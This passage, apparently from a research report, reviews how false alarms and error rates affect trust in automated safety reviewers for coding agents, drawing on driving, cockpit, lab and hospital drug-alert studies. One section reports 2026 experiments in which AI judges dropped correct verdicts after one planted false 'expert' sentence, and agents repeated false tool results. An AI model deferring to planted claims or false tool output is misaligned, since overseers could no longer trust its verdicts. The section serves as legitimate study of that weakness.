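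The model also fits some people badly. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, and the trust of some others swung up and down. Lowering a reviewer's error rate won't raise the trust of users like those four. Age may also matter. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults did after a self-driving car failed.

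### Early and late mistakes

In the same model, an early mistake causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a late one. Suppose a user starts with α at 60 and β at 20, which gives a trust of 75. If the first thing they see is a mistake, their trust falls to 46. If the mistake comes after 50 successes, their trust falls only from 98 to 94.

The order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final result, because the model only counts them. A user who sees the mistake first and then 50 successes also ends up at 94, if they don't give up at 46. Coverity's developers described people who did give up on the bug finder when its first few reports were false.

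Experiments with robots also suggest that the first failure reduces trust the most. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot. The robot had four pieces to place in each puzzle, and the researchers made it fail once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, an error rate of about 12.5% per piece. Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failures. It dropped to 5.69 after the first failure but did not change significantly after the second and third. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Nesset and colleagues with a similar result. The first failure may reduce trust the most because it comes early or because it is the first sign that the robot can fail, but these results can't show which.

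### Algorithm aversion

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies of this with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

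One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model predicted better than people. Yet people who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

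This result is hard to apply to an automated reviewer. A prediction of someone's percentile is rarely exactly right, so participants would have seen the model miss by some amount nearly every time. Users of a reviewer that wrongly blocks one good action in 250 see far fewer mistakes.

The same researchers later found that people largely overcome the aversion if they have some control (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. They learned that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most of them could then choose whether to use it.

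| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Replace 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust every prediction changed them by an average of only 4.7 percentiles, less than half of what the rules allowed. People who could change the predictions also did better than those who had to either accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use the model. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In another study, being able to adjust the model kept people from losing confidence in it after it made a mistake, and made them more willing to keep using it.

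Users who can easily override a false block have control similar to that of people who can make small changes to a forecast, so they may keep using a reviewer whose error rate would otherwise make them stop. The comparison is loose, though, because a small change to a forecast does little harm, whereas overriding a correct block can let a destructive command run.

People don't always lose trust after seeing mistakes, even without such control. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another, by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. In the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion, participants saw a short run of results and then made a single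 choice between the model and a person, whereas someone who works with a reviewer every day has time to learn where it goes wrong.

### What people think the error rate is

Even users who have read a published error rate form their own impression of a system's accuracy from what they see. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports a finding by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach that people's own estimates of accuracy directly affect their trust, and that underestimating it can lead to mistrust. These estimates can change even when the system stays the same.

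Honeycutt and colleagues ran three experiments with systems that were wrong 20% of the time throughout. In the first, 107 online workers checked whether a system had found the human faces in three rounds of 30 photographs. They thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Participants who also had to correct the mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes around faces took a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Trust ratings did not differ significantly in the expanded version of the experiment. An earlier version had found that giving feedback lowered trust, and the abstract reports that effect.

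In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether a system had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. This time, people thought the system became *more* accurate over the three rounds, although it hadn't changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because feedback on the passages was more subjective. A missed face is an obvious mistake, but people can disagree about which words best show what a passage is about, so they may gradually come to accept the system's choices. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave no feedback on the passages also thought the system had improved. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of items in each round.

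Whatever the cause, people misjudged the trend in both directions. So if users complain that a reviewer has got worse, the company should check the reviewer's measured error rate before concluding they are right.

### Why the kind of mistake matters

A driving experiment gives the clearest evidence that people can trust two systems very differently even when both have the same share of wrong alarms. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007), 64 drivers each spent about 27 minutes in a simulator and met 17 staged events. Five were real dangers, such as a parking car that pulled out into the driver's path. The other 12 looked similar but did not become dangerous, such as a parking car that only straightened its position.

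The drivers formed four groups of 16. One had no collision warning, and one had an accurate system that sounded only for the five dangers. The other two groups had systems that each gave 17 alarms, of which five (29%) were right.

Those two systems differed in when they gave their 12 wrong alarms. One sounded at the harmless events, so the driver could see what had set it off. Lees and Lee call these "unnecessary alarms". The other sounded 100 meters before or after each harmless event, so its false alarms seemed random. After the drive, people rated seven statements about their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

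| | Accurate system | Unnecessary alarms | Random false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Wrong alarms at which drivers braked | none given | 82% | 35% |

Drivers trusted the system with unnecessary alarms about as much as the accurate one, and both significantly more than the system with random alarms. The 82% partly reflects the events themselves, since drivers sometimes braked at them without an alarm. But the groups also differed when real dangers developed gradually. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, while those who had received random ones slowed down less and swerved more. When a car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive, the groups did not differ significantly.

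The system with unnecessary alarms flagged all 12 harmless staged events, so its false positive rate on them was 100%. A limit on that rate would have ruled out a system that drivers trusted at least as much as the accurate one.

Lees and Lee say that their experiment had low statistical power, so other researchers need to confirm the results. The alarms also came much more often than they would on real roads. At 35 miles an hour, 12 false alarms in 27 minutes is about 76 per 100 miles, compared with 0.45 in a field test Lees and Lee cite. Drivers may find even understandable alarms annoying after months of use. The random alarms always came near an event, which may have made them seem less random and reduced their effect.

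If a reviewer stops a coding agent from deleting old branches that the user did want to delete, the block resembles an unnecessary alarm, because the user can see why the command looked risky. Blocking a routine test run is more like a random alarm. A false positive rate counts both equally, but the second probably reduces trust more. Coverity's developers saw a similar effect from obviously stupid mistakes. Lees and Lee also cite experiments by Madhavan and colleagues in which people lost trust in an aid that missed targets they could easily see, even if it was better than they were at finding difficult ones.

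Repeating the same mistake may be no worse than making different ones. In the puzzle experiment, 18 people saw the robot fail in the same way three times and 36 saw three different failures, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports smaller losses when the failure was always the same, but the only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure.

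### Repairing trust

The puzzle experiment also tested how a robot can regain trust after a failure. Sometimes the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologized and asked the person to fix any problem. Sometimes it named the mistake, apologized and corrected it if there was anything to correct.

When the robot had put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it apologized than if it stayed silent. An apology that named and corrected the mistake was not significantly better than a vague one. After the robot froze for 15 seconds, its response made no significant difference to trust. But Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations restored trust better than general ones, so the value of detail remains uncertain.

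A reviewer has less opportunity to apologize than the robot did. It wouldn't block an action it had classified as acceptable, so it can acknowledge a false block only after the user or the agent objects.

Promising to do better is riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. In another, when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had made no response. A reviewer that checks thousands of actions will almost certainly make another mistake, so a general promise is likely to backfire.

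### Experiments with error rates near 5%

Yang and colleagues summarize two older experiments with error rates below 10%. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant in which a pump failed in two of 50 trials (4%). People's trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues gave people 20 good experiences with an automated system and one or two failures, an error rate of about 5% or 9%. Trust again fell sharply after the failures.

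People therefore react to a single mistake, even when mistakes are rare. But the drop in trust followed each failure, and neither result shows that trust would have survived at an error rate of 2% or collapsed at 8%. To find a threshold, researchers would have to compare groups with error rates above and below it.

One experiment used false positive rates on both sides of 5%, though it measured what people did instead of asking how much they trusted the system. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), 60 students operated a simulated mining drill while an alarm signalled when a cart on another screen was full. The alarm's false positive rate was 3%, 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the group. The alarms with more false positives also detected more of the full carts, so all four were equally good at distinguishing full carts from empty ones.

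The students checked the cart after about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the groups. Zuniga and colleagues think this was because the students lost so little by checking. The drill earned three minerals a second and a full cart earned 100, so a two-second look lost them at most six minerals. An alarm was therefore worth checking if it had more than about a 6% chance of being right, and in every group more than half of the alarms were right.

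## How do false alarms change what people do in experiments?

Checking an alarm took the students at the mining drill almost no effort, but false alarms matter more when checking takes attention away from other work. People then respond to alarms more slowly or ignore some of them, and in one experiment they did worse than people with no aid. In another experiment, an aid prone to false alarms improved performance. Most aids in these experiments gave false alarms far more often than a deployed gate does.

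### Meyer's prediction

The prediction that compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on how often the all-clear is right, comes from papers that Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, published in 2001 and 2004. Statisticians call the share of silences that are right the negative predictive value. In the notation used earlier, with *f* for the false positive rate, *m* for the miss rate and *b* for the base rate:

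negative predictive value = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) ÷ [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *bm*]

If an aid never misses anything, *m* is zero and the formula gives 100%, however many false alarms there are. Its user has good reason to doubt its alarms but no reason to doubt it when it stays silent. An aid that never gives a false alarm has a precision of 100%, however much it misses, so its user should act on every alarm at once. Researchers can therefore test the prediction by giving one group an aid whose only errors are false alarms and another group an aid whose only errors are misses.

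### An experiment with one kind of error at a time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran this test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting to the edge of a box while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its value from a bar and a needle, then compare it with a safe range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

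One group had no aid. The others heard a synthesized voice when the aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in advance whether their aid was imperfect and which way it erred.

The detection score in the table, *d*′, measures how well people distinguish failures from normal trials, regardless of how readily they report failures. Guessing gives a score of zero. For someone whose miss rate equals their false alarm rate, a score of 3.03 means being right about 94% of the time, and a score of 2.04 about 85%.

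| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | no alarms | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were right | no aid | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Detection score | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | no alarms | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures significantly worse than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures did not score significantly differently from the unaided group. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials, so overall accuracy can't explain the difference between them.

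As Meyer predicted, false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect aid, which is the cry-wolf effect. They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, probably after checking the gauge. But they also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so the checks were not very effective.

Misses affected only reliance, which also fits the prediction. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. But they watched the gauge closely when the aid was silent and overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

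False alarms also reduced reliance, which contradicts Meyer. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. To see whether they did, Dixon and colleagues measured how well students controlled the ball before any alarm or failure. Tracking error averaged 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The students with false alarms were apparently still looking at the gauge. Their tracking was also worse than the perfect-aid group's in trials without an alarm.

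The researchers suggest three reasons. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Or people may look at the gauge early to be ready when an alarm sounds. The last explanation is plausible because this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who heard nothing at the start of a trial could expect an alarm within seconds. In that case, the early looks would show that students were preparing for an alarm rather than doubting the silence. However, looking early didn't make their responses any faster.

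Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether false alarms matter more because they are easier to notice. In their experiment with red and green cues, students learned after each trial whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. False alarms still reduced reliance. The researchers suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about a system makes them check its all-clears.

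Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students in each group and acknowledge that their results don't rule out a single kind of trust behind both behaviors. The evidence better supports the conclusion that false alarms can damage reliance as well as compliance.

### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reached a different result with student pilots. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert warned them if the system expected it to pass within three miles. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments, each with 12 pilots. It made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the second.

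With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots' detection score rose from 1.89 to 3.38 and their average tracking error fell from 273.7 to 244.7. They responded to conflicts about a second more slowly in some conditions, such as when the tracking task was easy, but not significantly more slowly overall. This slowing is a small cry-wolf effect, and the pilots performed better despite it.

The improvement in tracking fits Meyer's model. The second alert missed fewer conflicts, so pilots could look at the traffic display less often when the alert was silent. The improvement in detection is harder to explain. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, which made them easier to judge. The second alert was also slightly better at distinguishing conflicts from safe passes, but they doubt this accounts for such a large gain.

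The two studies disagree less than they first appear to, because they compared different things.

| | Dixon and colleagues | Wickens and Colcombe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events that set off an alarm | 80% | 40% |
| Alarms that were right | 56% | about 70% |
| Real events missed | none | 10% |
| Comparison | an aid with only misses, or no aid | an alert with equal numbers of both errors |

In the first study, an aid that sounded in 90% of trials gave the students very little information, and they could do the task well without it. The pilots' alert was more selective, and allowing more false alarms greatly reduced its misses. The pilots also benefited from waiting, since an aircraft's path became clearer as it approached, whereas the students gained nothing by hesitating over the gauge.

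The pilots' results are limited because each experiment used different pilots. Nobody worked without an alert, so the results don't show that either version was better than none. Wickens and Colcombe recommend accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, but warn against allowing many more than they did in their experiments. When real events are rare, precision can fall well below 50%, and the cry-wolf effect may be much larger.

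### When is an aid worse than no aid?

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, is the usual source for a threshold of about 70%. It covers 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, says these came from 20 studies, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16.

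Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score, such as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference and −1 if it made performance worse. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt than help. Wickens and Colcombe cite the threshold as about 75%, which is within the interval.

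Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a finer measure. Instead of counting significant results, they calculated the size of each effect, as the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and obtained this line:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Reliability is the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right. The aid's estimated effect on performance is zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the earlier result, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. Without them, there would be no data below zero from which to estimate a threshold. The evidence that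 more reliable aids help more is reasonably good, but the evidence for a turning point at 70% is weak.

In a later experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved detection. This is consistent with a threshold between 60% and 85%, though an aid that fails to help isn't necessarily harmful. People also got the smallest share of the possible benefit from the most reliable aid, because they didn't follow it enough. Wiczorek and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment, where students would have scored better by always following the colored cue and ignoring the image.

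Rein and colleagues also looked for a false positive rate above which aids stop helping. Aids with higher rates at first seemed to help less, with the estimated benefit reaching zero at 51%, but this trend depended on four data points and reversed without them. They found no reliable relationship between precision and performance either. In one study they included, an aid for visual search improved performance considerably although only 23% of its alerts were correct.

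The 70% threshold doesn't apply to a gate, because reliability includes correct approvals as well as correct blocks. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 actions were harmful and the reviewer caught about 17 of them. The table compares that reviewer, at two false positive rates, with one that approves everything.

| | Approves everything | False positive rate of 0.4% | False positive rate of 5% |
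|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful actions blocked | 0 | 17 | 17 |

All three are far above 70%, and the useless one has the highest reliability. The 70% threshold came from laboratory tasks in which the events people had to find were mostly much more common, so an aid couldn't score well just by never raising an alarm.

### How many alarms do people answer?

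People seem to respond less often as precision falls, rather than stopping all at once below some level. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when half of the alarms were true, they answered about half of them.

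This is called probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. If a share *P* of alarms is true and a person answers that same share at random, their response will be right this often:

*P*² + (1 − *P*)²

People who match, answering alarms at the rate they are true, respond correctly 62.5% of the time whether 75% or 25% of alarms are true. They would be right 75% of the time if they answered every alarm in the first case and ignored every alarm in the second. But ignoring every alarm means missing every real event, so someone who cares more about misses than about false alarms should answer them all. Matching makes sense only if a person can tell which alarms are more likely to be true.

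About 10% of the students responded to either all of the alarms or none of them. According to Schuler, they ignored every alarm when the alarms were true 25% of the time and answered every alarm when they were true 75% of the time. A group's average response rate can therefore hide a few people who ignore the alarms completely.

If users of the gate in the earlier example behaved like the matching students, they would accept only about 30% of its blocks, because about 30% are correct. They would override about 12 of the 17 correct blocks. This estimate is pessimistic because users can read the blocked command and should recognize some of the dangerous ones.

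Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When people couldn't check an alarm, most of them either responded to at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. Only people whose alarms were true half the time or less made a habit of ignoring them. When people could check whether an alarm was true, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But a heavier workload made them start ignoring alarms again.

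Schuler also combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each percentage point precision rose, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by 0.74 points. For each point the negative predictive value rose, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by 0.89 points. Both results support Meyer's basic idea, and the two slopes did not differ significantly. If precision fell from 100% to 95%, unchecked compliance would fall by only about four points.

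In the same analysis, people became more likely to check an alarm than to follow it blindly when precision was below about 70%. For silences, the figure was about 60%. Schuler notes that these figures are close to the 70% threshold of Wickens and Dixon, but their threshold is a share of all verdicts and concerns performance, so the match may be a coincidence. The figures depend on only three studies of checking after alarms and two after silences. Since the analysis fitted straight lines, it couldn't have detected a sudden change in behavior.

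An experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler reviews, suggests that people respond more to a small rise in misses than to a similar rise in false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, had to fall from 90% to 70% before people cut their unchecked compliance with alarms by about 25%. Unchecked reliance on silence fell by as much when the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, dropped only from 98% to 93%. This result is the reverse of what Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found, and it is another reason to doubt that false alarms are always the more damaging error.

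### Language models as users of alarms

Language models now also read other tools' verdicts, for example to sort a bug checker's real warnings from its false alarms. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether the models rely too much on such verdicts.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations to judge whether C or C++ functions had security flaws. They also gave the models notes from an analysis tool, after falsifying some of them. A false alarm was a note that a safety check was missing when it was there, and a false assurance was a note that a missing check was present.

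False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on functions without the flaw from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao told it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognize most false assurances but usually didn't check them.

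In Meyer's terms, the models relied too much on the all-clear but responded to alarms with appropriate caution. The students in Dixon's experiment who got false alarms made the opposite mistake. They kept checking when the alarm was silent, even though silence always meant there was no problem.

But models can also give in to false alarms. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an agent has completed a task, and that can run code, query databases and inspect files to do so. The researchers added one false sentence to the instructions, stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. On four of the five sets of tasks, falsely reporting a failure did more damage than falsely reporting a success.

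This result may differ from Liu and Gao's because the claim was much harder to refute. A judge can disprove a note that a particular line lacks a check by finding the check, but Brown and colleagues claimed only that the agent had left some requirements unmet. Checking also wasn't enough to protect the judges. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then adopted the expert's verdict anyway. A claim attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to another model.

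The same problem occurs with tool outputs other than verdicts. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but false results. The models repeated the false result in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with a helper agent and 35.5% with a program that ran code. They often did so on questions they answered correctly without the tool. Larger models were generally more resistant, though not with every tool. By contrast, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that more capable agents deferred more completely to a tool that classifies items in a network.

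These results show that models can over-trust a tool, but not that they lose trust in one as its errors accumulate. The students in Dixon's experiment saw dozens of errors from the same aid and adjusted to them. The models judged individual results, usually with no record of how often the tool had been wrong before. A test of the cry-wolf effect in models would have to give them such a record and vary the error rate.

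### How far these error rates are from those of deployed gates

The false alarm aid in Dixon's experiment had a false positive rate of 80%, 200 times the 0.4% that Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode. It sounded about once every 33 seconds, while the gate in the earlier example would block about one action in 175.

But the gate's precision is lower. In Dixon's experiment 56% of that aid's alarms were right, compared with only about 30% of the gate's blocks. If compliance depends on precision, as Meyer's model predicts, users should doubt the gate's blocks even more than the students doubted their alarms. If compliance depends on how often false alarms interrupt people, the gate's false alarms should barely reduce it. The laboratory results don't show which explanation is right, because aids with many false alarms usually had both low precision and frequent alarms.

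The closest evidence comes from a few studies with low false positive rates. In an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, listed by Rein and colleagues, about one event in 20 needed a response. People did better with an aid that had a 3% false positive rate, and whose alerts were right 40% of the time, than with no aid. They did better still with an aid that had a 1% false positive rate and whose alerts were right 80% of the time. In a tractor simulator that Schuler describes, people worked with a collision warning that was right 95.4% of the time, and they learned when to follow it and when to check. These results don't suggest that people give up on an aid once its errors pass a few percent, but neither study tested events as rare as harmful commands probably are.

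Such a test would be hard to run in a laboratory. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, nearly three quarters of participants in an 80-trial session would never see a false alarm. A participant working at Dixon's pace of one trial every 30 seconds would need about 83 hours to encounter the 57 blocks in the earlier example.

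## Do professionals at work ignore alerts that are often wrong?

In many hospitals, doctors override more than nine out of ten warnings about the drugs they prescribe. Nurses at a children's hospital answered monitor alarms more slowly after a run of alarms that needed no action. In one study of air traffic controllers, however, almost half of the conflict alerts were false, but there was no sign that this made the controllers miss the true ones. The main difference seems to be that controllers can usually see the danger before the alert appears.

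### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record. If it finds a problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert.

In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted drug interaction alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020, 92,272 drug orders produced 7,098 alerts, and doctors overrode 6,551 of them. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023.

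In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied a much rarer alert at Sanford Health, a US health system. The alert appears when a doctor orders ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
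| Interacting drugs, Saudi hospital | 7,098 | 92.3% |
| Drug allergies, Alabama hospital | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| Painkillers and genes, US health system | 2,361 | 37.4% |

The lower rate for the gene alerts doesn't prove that they were more accurate. The alert removed the painkiller by default, so a doctor who wanted it had to choose to keep it. Massmann and colleagues also counted a changed dose as accepting the alert. In the Saudi hospital, doctors said they would adjust the dose in 1,781 cases, which were all counted as overrides. Counting those as accepted would lower that hospital's override rate from 92% to 67%.

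### Why an override is not an error

An override doesn't necessarily mean the alert was wrong. Two drugs may really interact, and the doctor may still be right to prescribe both and watch for a reaction. This was the most common reason for an override in the Saudi hospital.

| Doctor's reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 33% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 27% |
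| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 26% |
| No reason selected | 13% |

In the first two rows, which make up 60% of the overrides, the doctor agreed with the alert and promised to act on it. If they all did, only 37% of the hospital's alerts had no effect. But Alanazi and colleagues didn't look at what happened to the patients, so it is unclear how many doctors acted on the alerts.

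The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are weak evidence of why they did so. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the one already selected. "Interaction noted, will take precautions" accounted for 43% of the overrides there.

A better method is to have pharmacists or doctors check the patient's chart and judge whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which used this method. The share of overrides that the chart reviewers found appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interactions alone, it ranged from zero to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so most of the spread probably comes from differences in the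 alerts, the patients and the criteria.

Two of the studies show how misleading an override rate can be. One covered dose alerts in intensive care, and the other covered dose alerts for outpatients with poor kidney function. The table shows their results per 100 alerts.

| Per 100 alerts | Intensive care doses | Kidney doses |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 93 | 78 |
| Overridden appropriately | 83 | 23 |
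| Overridden inappropriately | 10 | 55 |

The intensive care doctors overrode more alerts, but the outpatient doctors made more than five times as many inappropriate overrides. A hospital that tried to reduce its override rate would start with the intensive care doctors, even though their overrides were more often appropriate.

An override may be judged appropriate even though the alert was correct and the doctor took it into account. In the studies in the review, "will monitor" generally counted as a good reason for an override if guidelines and the patient's chart supported it.

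An accepted alert can be just as ambiguous. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors who changed an order after an alert later placed the original order again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, but it would look like compliance in a log that records only the first click.

### Can doctors tell the good alerts from the bad?

If doctors use judgment to override alerts, they should override less often when an alert is more likely to matter. They did so with the gene alerts, where their override rate depended heavily on whether the patient had taken one of these painkillers before.

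| Patient's last prescription for such a painkiller | Share of alerts overridden |
|---|---|
| Never had one | 3.9% |
| More than 409 days earlier | 29% |
| Within 409 days | 75% |

Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day cutoff because it best separated accepted from overridden alerts in the same data, so another hospital would probably see a smaller gap between the last two rows. The difference between new and earlier users is too large to explain this way. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken the drug without trouble has a reason to doubt the alert. That reason isn't always good, because serious side effects, such as stomach bleeding, can come from long use at high doses.

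The allergy alerts in Alabama show no such pattern. In 70% of them, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues treat these as probable false positives. Yet doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had already had the drug and 98.8% for those who hadn't. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones.

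This looks like habit, an explanation Masud and colleagues consider, but the alerts for patients who had never had the drug may have been nearly as unreliable as the others. Only 9.7% of all the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while the rest concerned related drugs, which are often safe. If nearly all the alerts were wrong, a careful doctor would also override nearly all of them, so the override rate can't be used to distinguish careful doctors from those who no longer read the alerts. They would differ only in how they respond to correct alerts, and Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of harm from a drug.

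### Repeated alerts

Hospital researchers call declining attention to alerts "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two mechanisms. People may receive more information than they can sort through, or they may get used to an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

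Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference. These results only partly support the first mechanism, because overload from a heavy workload should also have lowered acceptance.

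The researchers found no support for the second mechanism. They had expected acceptance of six newly introduced reminders to fall steadily, but it did not. They also cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Ignoring reminders may also cause repeats, which could explain part of the finding on repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a vaccine, for example, the software may show it again at the patient's next visit. Ancker and colleagues used repetition as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand. Their results therefore concern the number of alerts more than the share that were wrong.

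The drug alerts are even weaker evidence about what causes fatigue, because the clinicians accepted so few of them (fewer than 1%) that acceptance could hardly fall further.

### Alarms at the bedside

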